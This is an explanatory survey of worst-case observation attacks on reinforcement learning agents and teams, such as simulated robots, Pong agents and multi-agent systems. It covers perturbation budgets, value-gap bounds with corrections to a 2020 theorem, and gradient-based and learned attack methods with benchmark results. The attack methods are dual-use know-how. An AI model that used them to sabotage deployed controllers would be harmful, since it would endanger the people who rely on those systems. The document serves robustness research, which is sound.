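# Worst-case observation attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning, and bounds on the value they destroy

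## Policies, values and perturbation budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and the outcome of each agent's action depends on what the others do at the same time. Researchers apply it to drone swarms, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids. The agents choose their actions based on observations, which are lists of numbers such as positions, sensor readings or pixel values. An attacker who can alter those numbers, even slightly, can make a well-trained team act badly without changing the environment itself. Researchers who study these attacks try to find the most damaging alteration of a given size, and to work out how much damage any alteration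 of that size could do.

### Two robots in a corridor

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with agents that must cover a set of landmarks, each going to a different one. A smaller version of that task, with invented numbers, is enough to define the terms.

Two robots are in a 10-metre corridor with a landmark at each end. At the start of each round, a coin toss decides which robot stands 4.8 metres from the left end and which stands 5.2 metres from it. The *state* is the full situation, here the two positions. Each robot's *observation* is a reading of its own position, measured from the left end. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn its observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. Suppose both robots follow the rule "go left if the reading is below 5, otherwise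 go right". The two policies together are the *joint policy*. The team earns 1 point in a round if each robot goes to its nearer landmark, 0.6 if each goes to its farther one, and nothing if both go to the same end.

Both robots share this reward, which is the usual assumption for cooperative teams. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) make this assumption for robot hands, quadrotors, traffic control and power grids in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) describe a more general model, the stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward function and may therefore compete with the others.

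The *value* of a state is the expected sum of future rewards from that state on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a team that earns 1 point in every round has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The two robots achieve this value as long as their readings are true. Under separate rewards, each agent has its own value, calculated by applying the same formula to that agent's rewards.

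### What the attacker changes and what stays true

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the standard model of the attack on a single agent, the state-adversarial decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker picks a false state ν(s) from a *perturbation set* B(s), which contains every false observation the attacker may show in that state. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). The reward and the next state then depend on that action and the true state s.

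Suppose the attacker can shift robot 1's reading by at most half a metre. Robot 1 stands at 4.8, but the attacker changes its reading to 5.2, and it turns right. Because it still moves from its true position, it arrives at the landmark that robot 2 is already heading for, and the team earns nothing. The attacker can do this from either starting position, so the value of the joint policy falls from 10 to 0.

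With several agents the attacker has one perturbation set per agent, and the joint set is their product. In a two-agent example from Han and colleagues with three states, the true state is s₁, agent 1 may see s₁ or s₂, and agent 2 may see s₁ or s₃. The attacker then has four combinations to choose from, and in one of them the two agents act on false pictures that contradict each other. No single-agent attack can produce that, and Han and colleagues give it as a reason why single-agent methods do not settle the multi-agent case. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the attacked joint policy as a product of two parts:

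π̃(a | s) = ∏ πⁱ(aⁱ | ŝⁱ) × ∏ πʲ(aʲ | sʲ)

where i runs over the attacked agents, who receive the false observations ŝⁱ, and j over all the rest, who receive true ones.

Random sensor noise does much less damage than a worst-case attack. If the error on robot 1's reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5 metres, it carries the reading across the 5-metre mark in 30 percent of rounds, and the team's value drops to 7. An attacker limited to the same half metre drops the value to 0, because it knows the true position and the policy and always pushes the reading the wrong way. The standard model of a team with imperfect sensors, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, fixes in advance the probability of each observation in each state. Han and colleagues prove that an observation attack reduces to that model if the attacker's rule never changes. A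 worst-case attacker, however, chooses its rule after seeing the joint policy, so the attack changes with the policy.

Observations are only one possible target. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature into attacks on states, actions, rewards and the model itself. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker sits between the agents and the environment during learning and corrupts what the agents learn by replacing their actions and rewriting their rewards. An observation attack on a trained team leaves the policy unchanged and exploits its responses. It can therefore cause only actions that the policy produces for some permitted false reading, whereas an attacker who overrides actions has no such limit. As a result, defences against one kind of attack do not transfer well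 to another. In more than 82,000 experiments by Li and colleagues, a team's robustness to disturbed observations was a poor guide to its robustness to disturbed actions or to changes in the environment.

### The value gap and the drop in an experiment

The *value gap* of a policy in state s is its value there without attack minus its value under attack from the same true state. The *optimal adversary* is the attacker that brings a fixed policy to its lowest possible value within the perturbation set, and the gap against it is

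V(s) − min over ν of V under ν (s)

For the robots' joint policy, the gap is 10 − 0 = 10. A team with a shared reward has one gap, while agents with separate rewards have one each. These gaps can differ in sign, since a false observation that makes one agent play badly may help its rival.

Finding the gap of a fixed policy is a different problem from finding the policy that does best under attack. Suppose robot 1 always goes left and robot 2 always goes right, whatever they read. They earn 1 in half of the rounds and 0.6 in the other half, which gives a value of 8.2 or 7.8 depending on where they start. That is worse than 10. But the attacker has nothing to work on, so the gap is zero and the value under attack is far above that of the original rule. A small gap alone is no merit, however: two robots that always go left also have a gap of zero, and a value of zero. (In larger games a policy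 that is best from every state at once need not exist.)

An experiment with one particular attack measures something else again. It yields the drop which that attack produced, and the optimal adversary can always do at least as much. The drop is therefore a lower bound on the true gap, and it may be a very loose one. Zhang and colleagues attacked one and the same policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, under an L∞ budget of 0.075, i.e. no number in the rescaled observation could change by more than that. The figures are average total rewards per episode, without discounting:

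| Attack on the same Hopper policy (L∞, ε = 0.075) | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 3,168 |
| Random noise | 2,915 |
| Guided by the value estimate from training | 1,799 |
| Largest possible change of action at each step | 1,505 |
| Guided by a value estimate learned for the attack | 779 |
| The last two combined | 734 |

Testing only random noise would have shown a loss of 8 percent. The strongest attack in the table caused a loss of 77 percent, and these results don't rule out a stronger one.

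Measured results sometimes show that an attack has missed the worst case. On a simulated humanoid, again under L∞, the policy that Zhang and colleagues tested scored slightly higher with random noise than without it (5,648 against 5,271). An optimal adversary would never raise the score, because it could always leave the observation unchanged. Zhu and colleagues, whose attacks aim to cause safety violations, found that a larger L∞ budget did not always make the attacks more effective. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst case can't get milder as the budget grows. An attack that weakens with a larger budget is therefore failing to find the worst perturbations, and its weaker results aren't evidence of robustness.

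The worst attack is hard to find partly because a perturbation can affect later steps. A *greedy attack* picks the worst perturbation for the current step and does not plan ahead. A *learned attack* comes from an adversary trained with reinforcement learning to lower the total reward over an episode, so it can do less damage now in order to steer the team into a bad position later. The distinction makes no difference in the corridor, because every round starts afresh. It matters in most tasks, so Li and colleagues test Gaussian noise, greedy attacks and learned attacks separately. A learned attack can still miss the worst case if training doesn't find it, so an upper bound on the gap requires a proof that covers every perturbation in the set.

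### L2 and L∞ budgets

The *budget*, ε, is the largest permitted size of a perturbation. Each robot reads a single number, so the size of a perturbation to its observation is unambiguous. When an observation has d numbers, or features, size can be measured in several ways. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. A perturbation that moves one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4 has an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.4.

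All perturbations with an L2 norm of at most ε form a ball. All those with an L∞ norm of at most ε form a cube with sides of length 2ε, although the literature calls this a ball too. The square of the largest change is never more than the sum of all the squares, and that sum is never more than d times the largest square. Hence, for any perturbation δ,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The L∞ ball of radius ε contains the L2 ball of radius ε and fits inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d. A perturbation that moves every feature by the full ε reaches the outer limit. With 100 features, an L∞ budget of 0.075 allows an L2 length of 0.75, ten times the nominal figure. With the humanoid's 376 features, the same budget allows an L2 length of 1.45. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker with 17 features, Zhang and colleagues set an L∞ budget of 0.05. That budget is close to the humanoid's, but it allows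 an L2 length of only 0.21, about a seventh as much.

These inclusions determine which results carry over from one norm to the other. A guarantee against every L∞ perturbation of size ε also holds against every L2 perturbation of size ε. However, an L∞ attack of size ε may use perturbations with an L2 norm as large as ε√d, so the damage it does is achievable with an L2 budget of ε√d but may not be with an L2 budget of ε. Most published attacks on multi-agent teams are L∞ attacks. Zhu and colleagues, for example, state their threat model for a general norm but run every experiment in L∞.

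Some budgets use neither the L2 nor the L∞ norm. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker may mask a fixed number of features per agent. This budget limits how many features change but not how much each one changes, so it has no equivalent in either norm unless the features have a limited range.

A budget ε is meaningful only when the features share a common scale. If each robot also has a sensor for its heading in radians, a budget of 0.5 allows a modest error of half a metre in position but an error of half a radian, or nearly 29 degrees, in heading. If position is recorded in centimetres instead, the same budget allows a position error of only half a centimetre. The usual remedy is to divide every feature by its typical spread before applying the budget. If the spread is one standard deviation, an L∞ budget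 of 0.075 lets the attacker move each feature by up to 7.5 percent of its standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues apply their budgets to normalized states in the robot tasks. In Atari games they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and allow an L∞ change of 1/255, which is a single step of brightness. Rescaling also changes the shape of the perturbation set. An L2 ball in the rescaled features is an ellipsoid in the original units, longest along the feature that varies most.

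### Budgets for an agent, a team and an episode

A budget must also specify whether ε limits each agent's perturbation or the joint perturbation of the whole team. Suppose the attacker may perturb each of n agents by an L2 length of up to ε. Concatenating these perturbations gives a vector of length up to √(n · ε²) = ε√n, so four agents at 0.5 each give a joint length of 1.0. A joint budget of ε is stricter than ε for each agent, because the attacker has to share it among the agents. A joint budget of ε√n is looser, because it permits everything the separate budgets permit and also lets the attacker use the whole ε√n on the one agent whose mistake harms the team most. In L∞ the separate and joint budgets are the same, since the joint length is the largest change to any feature of any agent, which is at most ε however many agents there are.

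The same arithmetic applies over time, so an L2 budget of ε at each of T steps permits a total L2 length of ε√T over the episode. The factors for features, agents and steps multiply. For example, an L∞ budget of 0.075 with 100 features per agent permits an L2 length of 0.75 for one agent at one step, 1.5 for four agents at one step, and 15 for four agents over 100 steps.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set an L2 budget directly for the whole episode. The square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all perturbations may not exceed B. In the video game Pong, the player's actions make little difference while the ball is far away, so an attacker with an episode budget can wait until the ball nears the paddle. Guarantees for the reward of a whole episode have to account for this timing. A per-step limit of ε prevents the attacker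 from keeping unused budget for later steps, but it allows a perturbation of size ε at every step.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems*, studied both a budget that has to last the whole game and one that refills at every step, in a game small enough to solve exactly. Two agents move around a circle of three locations for five steps, and two attackers try to make them mistake one location for another. Each attempt uses up part of the attackers' budget, and no norm is involved. Lu and colleagues computed the optimal attack for the whole-game budget by working backwards from the last step. It left the agents about 51 percent of their unattacked reward, while a random attack under the same budget left them about 84 percent. With a smaller budget that refilled at every step, the optimal attack left 28 percent and a random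 one about 54 percent. These results show how far a random attack can fall short of a known optimum, but not that a refilling budget is more dangerous, because the amount of budget each attempt uses and its chance of success differ between the two set-ups.

Zhu and colleagues treat the number of attacked agents, m, as a separate budget. It can't be absorbed into ε, because an attacker who breaks into one more sensor gains influence over an agent that no perturbation of the other sensors could give. In Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on safety costs, the leading term grows with the square of m but only linearly with ε. The damage also depends on which agents are attacked, and Zhu and colleagues choose them at random. A team of six has 20 possible groups of three, and the most damaging group is at least as bad as the average one, so these measurements too give only a lower bound on the worst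 case.

The damage from attacking several agents also doesn't simply add up. In the corridor, the team loses 1 point per round if either robot alone gets a false reading. If both get false readings, each goes to the far landmark, and the team loses only 0.4 points per round. An optimal adversary with access to both robots would therefore attack only one. In other cases, two small errors can be harmless separately but disastrous together. Zhu and colleagues define a term for the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects, and design their attack to exploit it.

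Li and colleagues compare a budget of 0.1 on every agent with a budget of 0.2 on one. For a team of four with equally long observations, both allow the same maximum L2 norm for the joint perturbation, whether the budget ε limits the L2 or the L∞ norm of each agent's perturbation. Even so, across their tasks, robustness to disturbances of all agents did little to predict robustness to a disturbance of one.

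### How far a policy moves

A perturbation does harm only by changing actions, so bounds on the value gap need a measure of how much the policy's output differs between the true and false observations. Suppose a robot goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1 on the true reading, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 on the false one. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In this example it is 0.3, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no actions.

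For a deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each observation, the distance is always 0 or 1. Under the rule "left below 5", shifting the observation from 4.8 to 4.9 gives a distance of 0, and shifting it from 4.8 to 5.2 gives 1. With continuous actions such as a steering angle, even an imperceptible change in the action gives a distance of 1. To get a usable number, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the actions of such policies before comparing them.

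The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from P to Q is the average, over actions drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability for the action divided by Q's. For the probabilities above it is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense: swapping P and Q gives 0.311, and there is no upper limit. Its advantage is that it has a simple formula for the Gaussian distributions from which many continuous-control policies draw their actions, whereas total variation is hard to compute for most distributions. An inequality links the two:

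total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.336, slightly above the true value of 0.3. When two agents draw their actions independently, the KL divergence between joint policies is the sum of the agents' individual divergences, while the total variation distance is at most the sum of their individual distances. If both robots shift from 0.9 to 0.6, the total variation distance between the joint policies is 0.45, below the sum of 0.6.

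The *Lipschitz constant* of a policy is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A gradual rule might lower the probability of going left in a straight line from 1 at 4 metres to 0 at 6 metres. Its constant is 0.5 per metre, so a reading that is off by half a metre can change the probabilities by at most 0.25. The sharp rule has no finite constant, because the probability jumps from 1 to 0 at the 5-metre mark.

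If both robots follow the gradual rule, the optimal adversary on robot 1 lowers the team's value from 4.56 to 3.66. The gap is 0.9, compared with 10 under the sharp rule, whose value under attack is zero. But without an attack, the gradual rule achieves less than half the sharp rule's value, because near the middle of the corridor the robots often choose the same end.

A Lipschitz constant, like a perturbation budget, is defined with respect to a norm. For example, an output equal to 0.1 times the sum of 100 features has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L2 norm and 10 in the L∞ norm. A budget of 0.075 therefore limits the change in output to 0.075 if the budget is measured in L2, and to 0.75 if it is measured in L∞. Multiplying the constant for one of these norms by a budget in the other gives a result that is wrong by up to a factor of √d, where d is the number of features.

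## The 2020 bound for a single agent

The total variation distance measures how much a false observation changes a policy's action probabilities. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that uses this distance to bound the value gap of a single agent. Many later bounds build on this theorem. It holds for any perturbation set, including an L2 ball, but all the experiments in the same paper use the L∞ norm.

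### The attacker's own decision problem

A state-adversarial decision process consists of the states, the actions, the perturbation sets B(s), the reward R(s, a, s′), the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and the discount factor γ. The attacker follows a fixed, deterministic rule ν that depends only on the current state.

When the policy π and the rule ν are both fixed, the agent behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with the policy π(a | ν(s)). Its value then satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the optimal adversary of a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues add a minimum:

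Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy. The term γṼ(s′) makes the attacker plan ahead, and without it the equation describes a greedy attack.

The proof treats the attacker's problem as a decision process. The attacker's actions are the false states, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Showing a false state outside B(s) carries a penalty so large that an optimal attacker never does it. Because this is an ordinary Markov decision process, standard theory implies that an optimal attacker exists and that it gains nothing from randomness or from remembering the past. The restrictions on ν therefore don't weaken the attacker, provided that the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation, and that the attacker's budget renews at every step. With a budget for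 the whole episode, the attacker would also have to keep track of how much it had left.

The equation can also be used to compute the gap, by starting with any guess for Ṽ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 an initial error of 100 falls below 0.01 within 917 sweeps. This works when the states can be listed and the transition probabilities are known, so it doesn't work directly for Hopper, whose observation consists of 11 continuous numbers.

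### An optimal policy that earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the equation with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃, and from S₃ back to S₁. The agent earns 1 for moving out of S₁ and 1 for staying in S₂ or S₃. Everything else earns nothing. (The transitions printed in the paper don't match its rewards. The version given here is the one that produces the published values.)

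The best policy without an attack is to move in S₁ and stay in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 every state has a value of 100.

The attacker may show any state in place of any other, so no norm is involved. In S₁ it shows S₂, so the agent stays. In S₂ and S₃ it shows S₁, so the agent moves. The agent earns nothing at any step and ends up stuck in S₁. Its value is therefore 0 in every state, and the gap is 100. This is consistent with the Bellman equation, because when Ṽ is zero in all three states, the minimum on the right-hand side is also zero in each.

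The policy is vulnerable because it relies on observing the state, which the attacker can hide. The example has no neural network, so the weakness can't come from a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or move earns 0.5 per step on average, and has a value of 50 with or without the attack.

### Theorem 5 and its proof

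Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the action distributions π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all true states s and all permitted false states ŝ. Let R be the largest absolute reward. Theorem 5 is the inequality

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ αδ, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]R

The constant α depends on the rewards and the discount factor but not on the policy. The perturbation set, including its norm and budget, affects the bound only through δ.

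The proof begins by merging the policy π and the optimal adversary ν* into a single policy, π′(a | s) = π(a | ν*(s)). The value of π under attack therefore equals the value of π′ without attack. The proof then only has to compare π and π′ in the same environment, where the distance between them is at most δ in every state.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already answered that question for a different purpose. They wanted to limit the harm that one training update could do, so they bounded the difference in return between any two policies. In the form needed here, their inequality leads to

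V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2Rδ/(1−γ) + 2γRδ/(1−γ)²

The first term compares the two policies in the states that π visits. In each state, the action probabilities differ by at most 2δ in total and rewards are at most R in size, so the expected reward differs by at most 2δR. The factor 1/(1−γ) sums this bound over the discounted steps. The second term accounts for π′ visiting different states from π.

The two terms add up to 2Rδ/(1−γ)², which is slightly more than αδ because Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor 1/(1−γ) in the first term when they restate the inequality. For R = 1, the corrected constant is 200 instead of 182 at γ = 0.9, and 20,000 instead of 19,802 at γ = 0.99.

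A two-state example shows that the theorem can fail without this small correction. In the good state, the right action earns 1 and the agent stays there. The wrong action earns −1 and leads to a bad state, where the agent earns −1 at every step from then on. The policy always chooses the right action when it sees the good state, and chooses the wrong one with probability 0.001 when it sees the bad state. The attacker always shows the bad state. With γ = 0.9, the value in the good state falls from 10 to about 9.80, a gap of 0.198. This exceeds the bound of 0.182 from Theorem 5 as printed, but is within the corrected bound of 0.2.

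*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) restates the inequality with the missing factor included. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) quotes Theorem 5 for an L∞ ball and derives a further bound from it. The quoted version has an unspecified constant in place of α, so the error in α doesn't affect it.

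### How tight the bound is

If every reward has absolute value at most R, every value lies between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), so no gap can exceed 2R/(1−γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 200. Since α is 19,802, the bound in Theorem 5 exceeds the limit, and so gives no information, once δ passes about 0.01. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 20, and the same happens once δ passes about 0.11.

A sharper bound follows from running two copies of the agent side by side, one with true observations and the other under attack. This bound is a new calculation. The closest published argument is in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which pairs two policies in the same way to bound the effect of a training update.

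Both copies start in the same state and use the same random numbers. If two distributions are at most δ apart, it is possible to draw one action from each so that the actions agree with probability at least 1−δ. As long as the actions have agreed, both copies are in the same state and have earned the same rewards. Counting the first step as t = 0, the probability of at least one disagreement up to and including step t is at most 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ⁺¹. After a disagreement, the two rewards at any step can differ by at most 2R. The gap is therefore at most

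Σₜ γᵗ · 2R · [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ⁺¹] = 2Rδ / ((1−γ)(1 − γ(1−δ)))

At δ = 1 this bound equals the maximum possible loss, 2R/(1−γ), so it never exceeds that maximum. Replacing 1 − γ(1−δ) with the smaller number 1−γ gives 2Rδ/(1−γ)², which independently confirms the corrected version of Theorem 5.

For R = 1 the bounds compare as follows:

| Largest distance δ | Theorem 5 as printed, γ = 0.9 | Coupling bound, γ = 0.9 | Theorem 5 as printed, γ = 0.99 | Coupling bound, γ = 0.99 |
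|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.198 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 198 | 101 |
| 0.04 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 792 | 161 |
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 1,980 | 183 |
| Largest possible gap | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |

The coupling bound can't be improved without more information about the environment, because the two-state example reaches it exactly for every δ. In that example, the agent can never recover from a wrong action. With γ = 0.99, even a one percent chance of that action at each step reduces the agent's value by half of the largest possible gap. The loose constant in Theorem 5 is therefore only part of the problem, since any bound that uses only γ, R and δ must also hold in an environment where no mistake can be undone.

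In most environments, a wrong action does less harm than in the worst case, and a bound can take that into account. Let M be the largest difference in value between two actions in the same state, when the agent follows π without attack afterwards. An identity that Achiam and colleagues use for the difference between two policies implies that the gap is at most δM/(1−γ). If a wrong action lowers the value by at most 2 points, so that M = 2, then at δ = 0.04 and γ = 0.99 the gap is at most 8, compared with 161 under the coupling bound.

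The corridor from the previous section is an easy case because each round starts afresh. Under the gradual rule, with robot 1 under attack and robot 2 treated as part of the environment, the half-metre budget moves robot 1's probabilities by 0.25. Robot 1's better action is worth 0.36 points more than its worse one, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.25 × 0.36 / 0.1 = 0.9, which equals the true gap. Theorem 5 gives a bound of 45.5. In larger tasks, M is unknown. An estimate learned from data can be wrong, so a bound calculated from it is no longer a certificate.

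When all rewards are positive, setting R to half their range instead of the largest reward also tightens either bound. Subtracting the same number from every reward changes the value with and without attack by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. In the three-state example, the change reduces R from 1 to 0.5, and the coupling bound becomes 100, the actual gap.

### From a change in action to a distance

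Suppose a policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the observation, while its standard deviation σ is the same in every direction and for every observation. If a false observation moves the mean action by a straight-line distance Δ, the total variation distance is

2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1 ≈ 0.40 Δ/σ for small Δ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A shift of 0.1 with σ = 0.5 gives a distance of 0.080.

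Theorem 6 in the 2020 paper has a constant of √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is twice the correct value. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues integrate the absolute difference between the two densities without halving it, although they include the half in the proof of Theorem 5. As a check, the KL divergence here is Δ²/(2σ²), so by the KL inequality from the previous section, the total variation distance can't be more than 0.50 Δ/σ. Unlike the slip in Theorem 5, this one errs on the safe side, because it overstates the distance and hence the possible loss. It makes no difference in a training penalty, because the weight of the penalty absorbs any constant factor.

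By this formula, at γ = 0.99, Theorem 5 stops being informative when the mean action moves by only 2.5 percent of σ.

The bound on the distance also depends on the norm used to measure the budget. Suppose the mean action has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L2 norm, and σ is 0.5. An L2 budget of 0.1 then moves the mean by at most 0.1 and gives a distance of at most 0.080. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the coupling bound on the gap is 179 out of a possible 200. An L∞ budget of 0.1 on Hopper's 11 features allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 0.33, so with the same Lipschitz constant the distance can be as large as 0.26.

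More noise in the actions lowers the distance, since σ is in the denominator. But the bound then applies to the noisier policy, which may score lower even without an attack.

For a deterministic policy, where the distance is always 0 or 1, Theorem 5 guarantees either no loss at all or nothing useful.

### Two attacks that need no critic from training

Finding the optimal adversary is infeasible in most tasks, so researchers use gradients to search for damaging false observations. Earlier attacks relied on the critic, a network that estimates values during training. A poorly trained critic misleads the attacker, and many training methods produce a critic that rates states but not actions. Lowering the estimated value of the false state itself is the wrong goal, as the section on aircraft explains. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed two attacks that work without the training critic.

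The *maximal-action-difference attack* looks for the permitted observation that changes the action distribution most, as measured by the KL divergence. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it maximizes

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

The gradient of this expression is zero at the true observation, where the difference is smallest, so a search starting there would not move. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the gradient steps to avoid this. After each step, they bring the result back into the perturbation set. For an L∞ budget this means clipping each feature separately, and for an L2 budget it would mean shortening the perturbation to length ε.

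With a fixed covariance matrix, the observation that maximizes this expression also maximizes the total variation distance. The attack therefore searches directly for the quantity in Theorem 5, one state at a time. But a large change in action isn't necessarily harmful. On Walker2d, under an L∞ budget of 0.05, this attack only reduced the ordinary policy's score from 4,620 to 4,469.

The *robust Sarsa attack* takes the consequences of an action into account. The attacker observes the fixed policy and trains a new network, Q(s, a), to predict the total reward that follows each action. Sarsa is the standard method for learning such predictions from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The attack is called "robust" because an extra penalty in training keeps the prediction from changing much when the action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the prediction may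 change sharply where the real reward does not, which would mislead the attacker. The attacker then searches for the false observation ŝ whose action π(ŝ) has the lowest predicted value in the true state s.

On Walker2d with the same L∞ budget, this attack reduced the score to 914. It is still greedy, even with a perfect network, because Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent observes the true state from the next step on. The optimal adversary also accounts for its later attacks, through the γṼ(s′) term in the Bellman equation.

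### Scores in 2020

Zhang and colleagues also used Theorem 5 to justify adding a training penalty for the largest change that a permitted false observation can cause in the agent's output. A later section describes this method and its successors. The table gives the average undiscounted total reward over 50 episodes. The robots' policies were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and the Pong agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which picks the action with the highest predicted value.

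| Task and L∞ budget | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, strongest attack | Regularized agent, no attack | Regularized agent, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Pong, 1/255 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |

The ordinary robots lost between 77 and 83 percent of their reward. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most one step of brightness lowered the agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The strongest attack on the robots was robust Sarsa, alone or combined with the maximal-action-difference attack. The strongest attack in Pong was a ten-step gradient attack.

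Agents trained with another algorithm were just as vulnerable. One that balanced a pole for a perfect score of 1,000 fell to 92 under an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.3. A regularized version still scored 1,000.

For the Atari games, Zhang and colleagues could sometimes prove that an attack was harmless. They bounded the network's output over the whole L∞ ball and checked whether any perturbation in it could change the agent's action. No perturbation could change the regularized Pong agent's action in any frame of the test games. Every attack within the budget would therefore leave those games, and the agent's score of 21, unchanged.

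In RoadRunner, the same method certified only 47.5 percent of the actions. The agent's average score was about 44,700 both with and without an attack, but this result covers only the attacks tested and does not certify the agent's performance against others.

### Learned attacks and later benchmarks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced a stronger attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They trained a neural network to solve the attacker's decision process. The network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the attack clips to the L∞ budget. The attack doesn't need access to the policy's internals, because the policy is part of the environment in which the attacker learns.

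| Task and L∞ budget | Ordinary: no attack | Ordinary: robust Sarsa | Ordinary: learned attack | Regularized: no attack | Regularized: robust Sarsa | Regularized: learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

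Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated runners with four and two legs, respectively. Robust Sarsa, a greedy attack, more or less stopped them. The learned attack made them run backwards, so their scores were negative, and each was more than a thousand points lower than under Robust Sarsa.

The learned attack isn't the optimal adversary either, although its inventors call it "optimal" in quotation marks. The regularized Walker2d agent in the table scored 4,487 without attack and 2,908 under the learned attack. The 2020 paper reports a regularized Walker2d agent with the same unattacked score, apparently the same agent, and the combined greedy attack reduced its score to 2,076 under the same budget. The learned attack, although the stronger method, therefore missed at least 800 points of possible damage.

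Recent work on walking robots supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Duan and colleagues attacked simulations of two commercial four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Their attack uses the sign of a gradient to choose its direction and learns which of the 34 features to perturb most, so its budget is in effect an L∞ bound. With a budget of 0.025, it cut Aliengo's reward by 33.9 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for the best purely gradient-based attack and 1.5 percent for random noise. With a budget of 0.1, it cut ANYmal's reward by 45.4 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for the best purely gradient-based attack and 1.4 percent for random noise.

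The paper also gives conditions for an attack to succeed, but these do not help explain the results. They depend on the sum of the changes in all the actions' probabilities, which is zero for every attack because the probabilities always add up to 1.

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence on a simulated moon landing and a simulated motorway, using gradient attacks but no learned ones. They set L∞ budgets for agents with a finite list of actions and L2 budgets for those with continuous actions, so their results for soft actor-critic (SAC), a continuous-control algorithm, are among the few measured under an L2 budget. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.05, a ten-step attack left SAC with 59 percent of its unattacked score on the moon landing but did not lower its score on the motorway.

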